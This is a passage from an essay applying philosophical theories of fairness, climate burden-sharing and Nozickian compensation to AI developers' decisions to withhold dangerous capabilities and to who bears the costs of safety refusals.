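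The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used such cases against people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom he called telic egalitarians. If they are right, he argued, it would be in one way better if sighted people went blind, even though this would not help people who were already blind. Telic egalitarians can reply that blinding people would still be terrible overall, because equality isn't the only thing that matters. Parfit's objection, which he called the Levelling Down Objection, is that it would not be better in any way.

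The American philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, thinks egalitarians can resist the objection. He rejects its assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. He argues that most people would think it bad if the wicked lived better than saints, even if no one would gain from changing that. The example may show that some kinds of unfairness are bad in themselves, but it doesn't help much in deciding about Mythos, because almost nobody thinks such unfairness is bad enough to justify taking a working defence away from a hospital.

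Parfit described another kind of egalitarian who avoids the objection. Deontic egalitarians care about inequality because of how it comes about, for example when someone distributing goods gives people unequal shares for no good reason. They can hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down. On this view, a freelancer whom Anthropic turns away can reasonably ask for access, but not for Anthropic to take it away from the banks.

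### When other people's access makes you worse off

Taking a positional good from one person can benefit others, contrary to the assumption behind the Levelling Down Objection. In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), Harry Brighouse writes that he and fellow philosopher Adam Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Education is the standard example. If everyone else applying for a job has a master's degree, a bachelor's degree helps a candidate less than it used to, though she knows as much as ever.

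With a positional good, levelling down can make the worse off better off. So even people who want only to help those at the bottom, and don't care about equality for its own sake, may have a reason to support it. The philosopher Devon Cass describes this as a new line of support for equal, or not too unequal, shares. In *Priority and Position* (2014), Christopher Freiman is unconvinced that goods such as education are positional in the way the argument needs. Most goods are only partly positional. A doctor's training helps her get a job ahead of other doctors, but it also helps her patients, who would gain nothing if every doctor knew less.

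The same mixture appears in the abilities that AI developers withhold. A new antibiotic helps a patient just as much whether one laboratory or fifty could have designed it. But laboratories compete for patents, grants and publications, so one that has to use a weaker model may lose to a rival it would otherwise have beaten.

Security is more complicated because attackers choose their targets. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year on 100 banks, one each on average. Ten banks then get a model that makes them impossible to break into, and the criminals move on to the other 90. Each of those now faces about 1.11 attacks a year, 11% more than if no bank had the model. But if the ten banks also find flaws in software that all the banks use, and the resulting patches stop 20 of the 100 attacks, the other 90 face about 0.89 attacks each, which leaves them better off than before even though they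 still can't use the model.

| Withheld ability | Does one user's access make those without it worse off? | Would refusing everyone help them? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing drugs | Rival laboratories, somewhat; patients, no | Rival laboratories might gain, but patients would lose |
| Finding flaws in shared software | Usually not, because they get the patches | No |
| Finding flaws in software only one organisation uses | Somewhat, if attackers move to easier targets | A little, but attackers would keep their own tools |
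| Testing clients' defences for money | Yes, if clients leave for better-equipped firms | Rival firms would gain, but clients would be less safe |
| Breaking into other states' systems | Yes | Yes, if other states also gave it up |

Refusing everyone is most attractive for the last of these, where one state's gain is largely another's loss. It is also hardest to arrange there, since each state would have to trust the others. For ordinary defence, the calculation about the banks is a better reason to make privileged users share what they find than to take away their access. For the same reason, Anthropic's practice of directing access towards makers of widely used software is easier to defend than a programme that only helped its members protect themselves.

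### Claims, lotteries and queues

A developer that can't admit everybody has to choose whom to admit. Christian Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out and defends John Broome's theory of fairness, which applies to such choices. Broome distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to the person who would receive a good, from other reasons for giving it to her, such as the benefit to third parties. Fairness concerns only claims. It requires that people get the good in proportion to the strength of their claims, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

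It follows that giving nobody anything is perfectly fair. Broome accepts this because he thinks fairness is only one part of morality. Claims should also be satisfied, and wasting a good that could help people is usually wrong. A doctor who can save either one patient or two others should not let all three die to treat them equally. So Broome could agree that switching Fable off for everybody was fair in one respect and still think it was a bad thing to do.

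Refusing everyone has more appeal when the parties are rivals. Piller gives the example of two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would each rather stay at home than draw lots and see the other win. Two firms competing for a public resource, or two states competing for a prestigious project, may feel the same. This fits the positional abilities in the table, and helps explain why a security firm left out of an access programme might prefer that no firm had access.

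Not everyone who would benefit from a capability has a claim to it. Piller notes that someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on the whole street. Broome has no complete account of where claims come from, though he mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude. A chemist who would merely enjoy using Mythos probably has no claim on Anthropic. A hospital that faces attacks from AI has a much stronger claim, especially on a developer whose models have made the attacks easier.

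This distinction shows a problem with how Anthropic chose members for Project Glasswing. It chose them by how many people an attack on them could affect, which measures total benefit. A patient in a small Danish hospital may have as strong a claim to protection as a customer of a huge American bank, but she counts for less because fewer people share her risk. In Broome's terms, Anthropic may have been right to put benefit first when a few flaws threatened hundreds of millions of people, but it gave up some fairness to do so.

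When a good can't be divided and there isn't enough for everyone, Broome recommends a lottery. A lottery is second best, since somebody still goes without, but it gives people with equal claims an equal chance. People with stronger claims should get a better chance. Suppose a developer can supervise 100 new organisations and 300 trustworthy ones apply, including 100 hospitals whose claims are twice as strong as the others'. A weighted lottery would give each hospital a 50% chance and each of the others 25%, so each group would get about 50 places.

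Critics of weighted lotteries object that nobody can calculate the weights. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) defends the lotteries against objections of this sort. A developer could get most of the benefit by sorting claims into two or three broad classes in advance. It would still have to screen out dangerous applicants first, because the lottery could otherwise pick one of them.

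Unlike a kidney, access to a model can be given to one person without taking it from another, but the developer has limited computing power, reviewer time and tolerance for risk. Computing power can be divided, so Broome's theory would favour sharing it in proportion to claims before resorting to a lottery. Reviewers' time matters more, because applicants have to wait their turn.

By Broome's account, a queue is fair if the order of arrival depends only on chance or the strength of people's claims. A queue for an access programme seldom meets this condition, because a large bank can finish the paperwork long before a two-person charity can. A developer could avoid this problem by accepting applications for a month and then drawing lots for the order in which its staff read them.

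## Who should pay, by the principles used to share the costs of climate policy?

Lotteries and queues can decide who gets a scarce ability, but somebody still bears a cost when others are refused it. Climate policy has the most developed theory of how to share a cost like this. Governments agreed on a UN framework convention on climate change in 1992, while scientists were still working out how large the danger was. Diplomats, philosophers and lawyers have argued ever since about who should pay to reduce it. The danger threatens everybody, but some countries grew rich from the activity that caused it, while others barely took part.

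In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the American philosopher Henry Shue separated four questions about a fair climate agreement: who should pay to prevent the warming that can still be avoided, who should pay to cope with the rest, what division of wealth would make the bargaining fair, and how to share out emissions. Limits on AI raise similar questions about who should bear the cost of the limits and who should pay for the attacks that happen anyway. Poor countries may have too little power to bargain over either, and developers still have to decide who gets the dangerous ability. Climate principles help most in deciding who should bear the cost of the limits.

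### Contributor pays

In a later paper, *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. He argues that someone who gains by imposing costs on others without their consent owes them at least as much as the unfair advantage they took. By this standard, rich countries owe a lot. Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%, according to UN climate panel figures cited in Rajamani's *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026).

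The main objection to making polluters pay is that many of them didn't know they were causing the problem and are now dead. Page (2011) points out in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* that some of their states have disappeared too. Shue replies that we shouldn't punish people for harm they couldn't foresee, but we often make them repair it. He adds that a Belgian born in 1975 still benefits from early industry in ways that a Bangladeshi born that year doesn't, so living Belgians are connected to the old polluters.

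Neither objection helps an AI company much, because frontier developers are young and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Identifying the contributor is harder, and there are at least three candidates.

Malicious users contribute most directly to the harm, because a dangerous capability is mostly harmless until somebody chooses to misuse it. But charging them can't fund the limits, because nobody knows in advance who they are, and the limits impose costs on honest people even if no malicious user ever appears.

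States and companies that race each other also contribute to the danger. Each has a reason to release a model before its safeguards are accurate, because its rivals might release theirs first. But it would be hard to say how much sooner a danger arrived because the United States feared China, or because China feared the United States.

The developer is the best candidate to pay, because it builds and sells the capability and can foresee the misuse. In 1974 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a limited version of this idea, the polluter pays principle, under which the price of a product should include the future costs of its pollution. Applied to AI, the price of a model would include the cost of making it safe. The time a biologist loses to a false alarm is part of that cost, so a developer following this rule wouldn't charge her for the refusal.

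A developer that withholds a dangerous ability, however, has already reduced some of the risk. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused hardly any of BioTIER's questions, so it did little to hinder honest biologists or to stop dishonest ones. If developers had to pay for each refusal but not for each dangerous answer, the more careful company would get the larger bill, like a factory taxed for fitting a filter while its neighbour pollutes untaxed. The contributor principle has to charge developers for the danger they add, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

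### Beneficiary pays

Page thinks that people who profit from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they did nothing wrong. He compares rich countries to someone who receives the interest on stolen property. The duty ends when the beneficiary has put the injustice right or given up the whole benefit. This approach avoids arguments about polluters who have died, because the benefits of their pollution remain.

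It is hard to work out which benefits count. Nobody can say how much of Germany's wealth came from burning coal and how much from good schools. Some beneficiaries are also poor, and Page would let them keep enough to meet their citizens' basic needs.

An AI developer gains sales and its customers get their work done faster, but the limits also benefit people, including those who have never used a chatbot. Suppose that limits on AI's biology capabilities cost a million specialists $500 a year each and protect all eight billion people in the world. Shared equally, that $500 million loss would come to about 6 cents per person a year. This is a good argument for asking the public to carry some of the cost, which is serious for the specialists who bear it now but would be trivial if everyone shared it.

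A developer that creates a danger shouldn't be able to make everyone else pay for protection from it, so the public shouldn't bear the whole cost. The two kinds of benefit suggest different payers, and a fair split would depend on how much of the danger would exist without that developer's model.

### Ability to pay

Shue also defends the principle that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort. He imagines three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, in a place where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third, the poorest pays only $300, compared with $3,000 for the richest, but is left with $600, which is too little to live on.

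Critics reply that taking more from those who have more gives people less reason to produce. Shue accepts that incentives matter, but needing some incentive does not mean needing an unlimited one, and how much people need is a question of fact.

The more serious objection is that the principle ignores how people got rich. In Page's example, Australia would pay slightly more per head than Germany because it was slightly richer per person in 2006. But Australia had emitted about 580 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person since 1900, while Germany had emitted about 890. Similarly, a rich developer with strong safeguards would pay as much as an equally rich one with none.

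Simon Caney combines two principles. In the version Page quotes, people should pay for the climate change they caused, as long as this doesn't push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy should pay the rest, and those whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more of it. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that this view doesn't distinguish emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid, and that under it poor people would pay very little even for costs they created.

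Page would use all three principles in turn. Ability to pay would excuse the poorest states, past emissions would set every other state's share, and the gains from industry would adjust that share up or down. He thinks Caney never explains why contribution should come before ability to pay. Caney's order has a practical advantage in AI, because making the developer pay first gives it a reason to build a more accurate classifier, which taxing the rich would not.

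### Equal shares and existing use

Two other principles divide up the permitted emissions rather than the costs. Each party's cost is then whatever it must give up to stay within its share.

One option is to give everyone in the world the same emissions allowance. The best argument for this is that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. Page reports that Oxfam, for example, proposed that countries emitting less than 2 tonnes per person a year should owe nothing. The usual objection is that needs differ, since people in cold countries need more heating. A Carnegie Council (2007) article warns against turning such an allowance into a human right, because a right to pollute would conflict with the right to an adequate environment.

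The principle of equal shares fits AI badly. A company made the model, so the claim that it belongs to everyone is weaker than it is for the atmosphere, though people whose writing was used to train the model may have some stake. Even a small allowance of help with building a virus could be enough to start a pandemic, whereas a small allowance of carbon does almost no harm.

The other option is to let existing users keep what they have, or to cut everyone's use by the same percentage. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 partly followed this approach by setting rich countries' targets as percentages of their own past emissions, usually those of 1990. People have planned and invested based on what they were allowed to do, and big emitters are more likely to sign an agreement that respects this. But this approach rewards those who polluted most and locks out latecomers.

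AI access already works a little like this. Anthropic, for example, plans to move existing Glasswing members into its top security tier. It has decent reasons, since it has already checked these organisations and interrupting a defender's work is dangerous. But this means that a hospital's chances of getting access in December depend partly on whether Anthropic had heard of it in April.

### Which uses are vital?

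Shue is best known for distinguishing subsistence emissions, which people need to meet vital needs, from luxury emissions. He drew the distinction in 1992, when economists were proposing markets in emission permits, to protect people too poor to afford anything but fossil fuels. A market would cut emissions wherever that was cheapest, which might mean pricing a family out of its cooking fuel so that someone else could keep a second car.

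The subsistence uses of a withheld AI ability would be those that protect life or health and have no good substitute. Diagnosing an infection, treating a poisoning and keeping a hospital's computers running would usually qualify. Helping a consultancy win clients or a laboratory publish a month earlier would be a luxury use, even if a valuable one. A large firm's vaccine research could also be a subsistence use, because the person in need is often a patient rather than the user, whereas in climate policy the poor family usually burns the fuel itself.

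Developers should still block some vital uses. A poor family's cooking fire adds very little to global warming, but answering a clinic's question about growing a dangerous pathogen can help an attacker as much as answering anyone else's.

Shue's later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, suggests a solution. Non-carbon energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel, so he writes about subsistence energy rather than only subsistence emissions. The family needs energy, whether or not it comes from coal, just as the clinic needs a diagnosis, whether or not it comes from the restricted model. If a developer won't answer the clinic's question, the clinic's strongest claim is that somebody should meet the need in another way, by sending it a validated test or a specialist. A luxury user who has been refused has no such claim.

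### Dividing a cost of 100

In this example, a safety rule halves the use of an AI's biological ability. A developer, a drug firm in a rich country and a clinic in a poor one all want to use it. Their full use this year would be worth 200 (in thousands of dollars), with 40 going to the developer's own scientists, 100 to the firm and 60 to the clinic. The rule permits use worth only 100, so it costs 100. The second column lists the other assumptions, all invented for illustration.

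| Way of sharing | Assumption | Developer pays | Firm pays | Clinic pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | Each loses half its use | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Contributor pays | The developer caused 80% of the danger, and the firm caused 20% by helping to fund the model | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Beneficiary pays | Last year's gains from the model were 500, 450 and 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Ability to pay | Money left after essential spending is 9,000, 3,000 and 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
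| Equal shares per person | They have 30, 50 and 20 staff, and each person may use 1 unit | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Existing-use rights | Last year's use was 40, 60 and 0, and each may keep that | 0 | 40 | 60 |

In the contributor, beneficiary and ability rows, each party first loses half its use, and payments between the parties then bring the totals to the figures shown. The clinic ends up paying little or nothing. Shue found the same agreement among his principles for climate policy, which all implied that rich industrial states should bear the costs first.

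Both ways of sharing out permitted use are worse for the clinic than doing nothing. The clinic does badly under existing-use rights because it arrived late, and under equal shares because it has few staff. The result under equal shares depends on who gets an allowance, though. If the clinic's thousands of patients each got one too, it could keep all 60 and the other two would lose the whole 100.

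The contributor row is the least certain, because it leaves out malicious users and racing states. Suppose unknown malicious users account for half of the danger. The developer and the firm then owe only 40 and 10 as contributors, and Caney would have the wealthy pay the remaining 50. Dividing that by the wealth figures in the table adds 37.5 to the developer's share and 12.5 to the firm's. Their totals are 77.5 and 22.5, close to the 80 and 20 they would owe if they had caused all the danger. If racing states had caused that half instead and agreed to pay for it, taxpayers would owe 50, the developer only 40 and the firm 10.

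The developer might also pass its share on to customers. If it recovered the whole 80 through higher prices and the clinic accounted for 1% of its sales, the clinic would pay 0.8. So the clinic does far better under contributor pays even if the developer ends up paying nothing.

### Should fairness stay out of the safety rules?

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Posner and Weisbach argue that climate negotiators should leave most of these arguments aside. They favour a climate agreement and more help for the world's poor, but they think the best, and possibly the only, way to get an effective treaty is to keep redistribution and historical wrongs out of it. If rich countries refuse to sign a treaty that makes them pay for past wrongs, poor countries suffer most from the warming that follows. Rich countries that want to help poor ones could give them cash to spend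 as they see fit.

The strongest reply comes from another law professor, Farber (2012), in *Climate Justice*. He points out that nobody is offering large cash transfers, and that Posner and Weisbach admit how hard it is to make aid work. He calls their argument the "fallacy of the hypothetical alternative" because they reject a feasible way of helping people in favour of a better one that nobody will carry out.

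Farber also questions what counts as the neutral starting point. If a treaty counts losses only in money, the destruction of a film star's beach house can matter far more than the loss of a Bangladeshi family's only home. Without transfers between countries to even things out, he argues, countries should aim for equal sacrifices of welfare rather than equal spending on the last tonne of emissions they cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes a related view, that deciding who should pay for climate policy requires drawing on wider values, such as a right to a decent standard of living.

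Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Farber notes that Posner and Weisbach find it plausible to give developing countries more time to cut emissions, and that they would accept somewhat deeper cuts by rich countries if poor ones gained substantially. Farber agrees that pushing claims of justice too hard could wreck an agreement, but he thinks ignoring them could too.

In AI, there is a good case for keeping a developer's judgment of how dangerous a question is separate from decisions about who should pay. If a classifier let through riskier questions from poor countries, an attacker could exploit it by faking an address. Nor should a company delay an urgent safeguard until everyone has agreed who will pay for it.

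The case is much weaker when a developer chooses which harmless or low-risk uses to restore first. Suppose its engineers have time to fix only one of two false alarms. One costs a drug company $1 million a year. The other blocks answers that would save 30 lives, but its cost is counted as $50,000 because that is all the clinics that need the answers could pay. Going by the money, the engineers should help the drug company. That would be defensible if someone then paid to save the 30 people in another way, but nobody has promised to. Cash is also a poorer substitute here than in climate policy, because it can buy a solar panel but not an ability that every capable developer refuses to sell.

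### Avoiding harm before sharing burdens

Caney (2014), in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, distinguishes sharing burdens fairly from avoiding harm. Someone concerned with fair burdens starts with the people who might have to pay and works out what each owes. Someone concerned with avoiding harm starts with the potential victims and works out who has to do what to protect them. The two aims can conflict when one country won't do its share. Avoiding harm may then require another country to do more than its share, because people on a flooded coast shouldn't suffer for the first country's selfishness.

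So a developer that has found a catastrophic ability should withhold it even if the burden falls on the wrong people. It can't excuse a release by saying that the biologists were bearing too much of it. But the duty to act first doesn't settle who should pay in the end. A firefighter may break down a neighbour's door to reach a fire, and the neighbour can still ask someone to pay for the door.

People harmed by a precaution count too, as Sunstein's criticism implies. If a limit prevents 100 expected deaths a year and delays research that would have saved 30 people, it should stay, and the remaining question is who should help the 30. If the delay causes 150 deaths, the limit should go, even if people share its costs fairly.

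### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, which binds them even without a treaty. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had led a campaign for the ruling, and 132 countries co-sponsored the request (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). A state can meet this duty even if harm occurs, provided it takes enough care. The standard of care is stringent and depends on what each state is able to do.

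The Court held that, in sharing the burden, states should take account of past and present emissions and of what each country can now afford. This combines the contributor principle with ability to pay, much as Caney does. Rajamani considers it a significant step, because the climate treaties contain no clear agreement that historical emissions should count. She also notes that the Court left the legal status of the burden-sharing principle vague.

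The Court did not accept "polluter pays" as part of the law it was applying, because no climate treaty includes the principle and states haven't agreed that it binds them directly in their dealings with each other. It noted that many national laws use the principle, mostly by making private companies liable for specific hazardous activities whether or not they were careless. These laws are a much closer model for charging an AI developer than any rule between states.

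The opinion isn't binding. The UN General Assembly backed it in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). The opinion concerns greenhouse gases, so it creates no duties about AI. If a court ever reasoned about AI in the same way, the heaviest duty of care would fall on the countries with the most capable developers, chiefly the United States and China. This would still be open to argument, because much depends on how one defines a state's circumstances, according to Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026).

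Most of this law is about people harmed by too little care, with less attention to people harmed by the precautions themselves. The Assembly's resolution, however, urges governments to make sure that climate policies protect the rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living. A rural clinic that loses a diagnostic tool because of a safety rule could make a similar demand of AI policy.

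### Where the analogy fails

Page notes that a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so countries can count tonnes, cap them and trade them. AI has no such unit, because a thousand honest questions about viruses may add no danger, while one malicious question might add a great deal. It would therefore be wrong to charge a virologist who uses a model all day as if she were a heavy polluter.

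Halving use, as in the worked example, is also unrealistic, because a withheld ability is often all or nothing. Letting people do half as much virus design wouldn't halve the risk if one design is enough to cause the harm. People can still share the money, computing power and reviewers' time that a precaution requires.

The contributor principle spares poor countries in both cases because they did little to cause either problem. But in climate policy, many of the people who should pay are different from the people they would protect, who are often poorer or not yet born. With AI, a classifier that blocks a biologist's question also makes her safer from a pandemic. Because she benefits, she can object only to the part of the burden that exceeds her fair share.

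Poor countries also have less bargaining power over AI than over climate. Rich states need poor countries to limit their emissions, so Shue argues that poor countries may set terms. He compares them to a starving man whose neighbour asks him to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof. The man can reasonably ask for a meal first. An American developer, by contrast, can block a question from Malawi without Malawi's help. A poor country would have something to bargain with only if rich ones wanted it to restrict open-weight models too, and if it agreed, it would lose the substitute it now relies on when an American model refuses.

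## Are people whose access is limited owed compensation?

Neither a poor country whose clinics are refused access to an AI capability nor a virologist in Boston who is refused it can make the developer pay compensation. Someone may still owe them something. Climate policy divides a shared cost among everyone involved, but a claim to compensation starts with one party's loss, and its strength depends on who caused the loss and why.

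### Nozick's epileptic driver

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known argument for compensation. Nozick, an American libertarian, defends a minimal state that does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Yet he thinks that people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer sometimes have to compensate those they stop.

Nozick's example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Any one of them might drive all his life without hurting anybody, but nobody can identify the harmless ones in advance. He asks why such a person should "bear the full burden of our inability". In a society built around cars, someone who can't drive needs taxis or a chauffeur to live as other people do. A vaccine researcher is in much the same position when a classifier can't tell her from a poisoner who types the same words.

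Not every ban requires compensation. A woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing, and neither do neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous but profitable process. So Nozick first limits his principle of compensation to important activities that almost everybody does, though some people do them more dangerously than others. He soon sees that whether an activity qualifies depends on how one describes it, since playing Russian roulette is also a way of having fun. The same problem arises with limits on AI, because asking how to grow a virus is unusual, but the same request can be described as asking a computer for help with one's job, which is common.

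Nozick's final version drops the list of normal activities and compares people's situations instead. If a ban on actions that only might harm others puts someone at a disadvantage, those who gain security from the ban must compensate them for that disadvantage. Being at a disadvantage means being worse off than is normal, not just worse off than without the ban. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process but has other good ones gets nothing. If the process was his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks he perhaps should get something. By this test, a drug company that falls back on a weaker model and its own chemists probably has no claim, while a freelancer who lives by testing clients' defences may have a good one.

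Nozick also limits the amount of compensation. If taxis cost the epileptic man $6,000 a year and a car would have cost him $4,000, he should get $2,000. He can't demand the highest price that nervous neighbours would pay to keep him off the road, because his staying off it leaves them no better off than if he didn't exist.

The principle also guards against excessive caution. If a ban helps the people it protects less than it disadvantages the people it stops, the first group won't pay enough to compensate the second, and Nozick thinks the ban should then not go ahead. The limits in the earlier example, which cost specialists $500 million a year, would pass if everyone in the world valued the protection at more than about 6 cents a year. This works badly as a literal test, because people may not pay if they are poor or hope that others will pay instead.

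### Objections to the principle

Nozick argues that someone can have a right to forbid an activity only on condition that she pays compensation. This is his reply to the objection that people either have a right to forbid the activity and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it. Many legal systems let a government take a field for a road on the same condition.

A more damaging objection is that Nozick never explains what counts as a disadvantage, and he admits that he has no theory of it. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield tries to work out what the theory would need. Full compensation makes up for everything a person has lost, as she herself values it. Handfield thinks Nozick must mean something more objective, based on what people in general would lose. His example is a woman who loves hunting down those who have wronged her. If a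 state forbids this and gives her police protection, she is worse off, but she isn't disadvantaged in Nozick's sense. The same would be true of an engineer who loses only the enjoyment of using the best model.

Handfield suggests that a standard payment may be fair when money can easily replace what people lose, but he concedes he has no fully satisfactory answer to someone who says her own loss is different. This is a serious problem for limits on AI because the people who lose most have unusual needs. Help with toxins is worth a great deal to a poisons specialist but almost nothing to the average user, so a payment based on the average user's loss would be close to zero. A fair standard would have to compare the specialist with others in her profession.

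### Public burdens in American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Armstrong v. United States*, firms had supplied materials to a shipbuilder that defaulted while making boats for the navy. State law gave the unpaid suppliers liens, which are claims on property until a debt is paid. When the government took over the unfinished boats, the suppliers could no longer enforce the liens. In June 1960 the Supreme Court reversed a ruling against the suppliers by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia's *ARMSTRONG et al. v. UNITED STATES (1960)*. It reasoned that the government shouldn't be "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that, in fairness, the whole public should bear.

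That reasoning fits blocked biologists well, but the law would probably do little for them. The suppliers owned liens, and the government destroyed their value. A biologist who never had access to Mythos has no right to it, and the amendment restricts the government, not Anthropic. A firm like Legion LegalTech, which lost a service it was already using, is closer to the suppliers' position, but a subscription that the seller can withdraw is a weak kind of property.

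### Reciprocity in quarantine

Public health officials also restrict people who may be dangerous through no fault of their own. In *Is there a moral obligation not to infect others?* (1995), John Harris and Søren Holm argue that everyone with an infectious disease has a duty to avoid passing it on. They use colds and flu as examples because a duty that holds for mild illnesses must hold generally. But a worker who stays at home with flu may lose wages, and they think it unreasonable to expect this of her if her community leaves her with the whole burden, a principle they call reciprocity. Society could instead let her go to work and compensate the colleagues she infects, which might cost less because nobody would have to police her duty to stay at home. This alternative wouldn't work for an engineered pandemic, because the people it killed could not be compensated.

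An honest biologist whose question is blocked is more like someone quarantined after being near a flu patient than like the patient. Most people in quarantine turn out not to be infected, but officials can't tell who is. Her claim to compensation is therefore at least as good as the patient's, though her burden is usually much lighter because she isn't confined to her home. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* argues that compensation should be proportionate to the sacrifice, so food and water alone may be too little for someone in isolation. By the same reasoning, a pupil whose homework question goes to a weaker model is due almost nothing.

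Some governments instead charged people for the restriction. Australia made returning travellers pay for their own hotel quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. The travellers interviewed for *Reciprocity, Fairness and the Financial Burden of Undertaking COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine* generally accepted that quarantine was necessary, but many thought it unfair to have to pay for it. Anthropic does something similar on a much smaller scale when it bills a biologist for a request that its classifier blocked.

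### Did paying people to isolate work?

If people obey a restriction more readily when they don't lose wages, the public has a self-interested reason to compensate them. Bodas and Peleg (2020), in *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*, asked Israeli adults whether they would quarantine for two weeks on a medical official's instructions. In February 2020, 94% said yes if the state replaced their lost wages, and fewer than 57% said yes if it didn't. By the third week of March, when cases and worry had risen, the figures were 96% and 71%. But people don't always do what they say they will in a survey, and respondents answered the question about quarantine without pay right after the one about quarantine with pay, which invited them to compare the two.

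From September 2020, England offered £500 to people on low incomes who had to isolate and couldn't work from home. CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, asked 34 councils for their records and found that they had paid only about 35% of claims. Some councils ran out of money for the part of the scheme they controlled, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

The Joint Biosecurity Centre's *Improving testing and self-isolation adherence in low-income groups* (2023) estimates that people who did get the money took about 18% more COVID tests than similar people who didn't. That is only about one extra test a month for every 67 recipients, and the analysts didn't measure whether people stayed at home.

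Making the payment more generous didn't help much either. The UK Health Security Agency tested support for isolation in 16 local pilots, summarised in UKHSA (2024). Kirklees raised the maximum to £1,000 and asked for less proof of lost income, but evaluators found no effect. Bradford opened the scheme to people earning up to £500 a week instead of £350. More people then answered contact tracers' calls, but they named fewer contacts. In her preface to the reports, the behavioural scientist Dame Theresa Marteau concludes that the pilots left isolation rates "largely unchanged", but adds that they were too small to detect any but large effects (Marteau 2024).

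Paid sick leave has a better record. A 2020 US law gave it to workers in some states who had lacked it. *COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten The Curve* (Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth, 2020) reports that those states saw 400 fewer confirmed cases a day compared with states where workers already had sick leave, or about one fewer for every 1,300 newly covered workers. At the American restaurant chain Olive Garden, the share of workers who reported having sick leave rose from 23% to 66% in a year, and fewer worked while ill, according to *Olive Garden’s Expansion Of Paid Sick Leave During COVID-19*.

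These studies measured different things in different countries, so the comparison is rough. But sick pay comes with a worker's wages, while an English worker had to apply for the £500 and had about a one in three chance of getting it, so people living from week to week couldn't plan around it.

The argument that compensation encourages compliance is weaker for AI, because a classifier blocks a request whether or not the user cooperates. But a biologist who expected a credit and a quick review might wait for them instead of sending her question to an open-weight model with few safeguards. Nobody seems to have tested whether compensation has this effect.

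### Compared with what?

Nobody had the withheld abilities a few years ago, so a developer can argue that a biologist with the weaker model is better off than before and has lost nothing. Suppose a small laboratory earned $100,000 a year before it used AI and now earns $110,000 with the models it can get. Some of its competitors have the withheld ability, and similar laboratories now earn $125,000 on average. The small laboratory would earn $150,000 if it had the ability too.

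| What the laboratory's $110,000 is compared with | Amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own income before AI | $100,000 | None, since it gained $10,000 |
| The normal income of such laboratories now | $125,000 | $15,000 |
| Its income if there were no limit | $150,000 | $40,000 |

The first comparison is too strict. It would also deny the epileptic man compensation because his great-grandfather managed without a car. The last would make the public pay for every profit that a safety rule prevents, including the factory's. Nozick's idea of disadvantage supports the middle one, which seems the most reasonable.

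The middle baseline changes over time. A driving ban in 1890 would have barely disadvantaged epileptic people, since hardly anyone had a car. In April 2026, when about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, it was also normal for a security firm not to have it. If most firms get such a model, the ones left out will gain a claim to compensation.

This baseline also has the odd result that a developer would owe nothing if it refused everybody, because nobody would fall below normal. That would be a bad reason to refuse everybody, so the baseline can't be the only test of whether a limit is fair.

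Some people and institutions are worse off by any of these comparisons, such as a hospital whose attackers have gained more from AI than its defenders have. People who lose an ability also have a claim because they are worse off than they recently were, and that claim is stronger the longer they relied on the ability. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the June order cut it off, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

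### Is a refusal to sell a ban?

Nozick's principle applies to people who forbid something. A car dealer who won't sell to an epileptic man hasn't forbidden him to drive. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't forbid anyone to design a protein when it declines to help. Nozick believed strongly that owners should be free to decide what to do with their property, so he would probably think Anthropic owes no compensation.

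A company isn't exempt from the duty to compensate merely because it is private. In Nozick's account of how a state could arise, the body that owes compensation is a private protective agency that sells security to its clients. It grows so strong that it alone decides which methods other people may use to enforce justice against those clients. It claims no right that others lack, but it has the power to act on its own judgement, so it owes protection to the people it has prevented from defending themselves.

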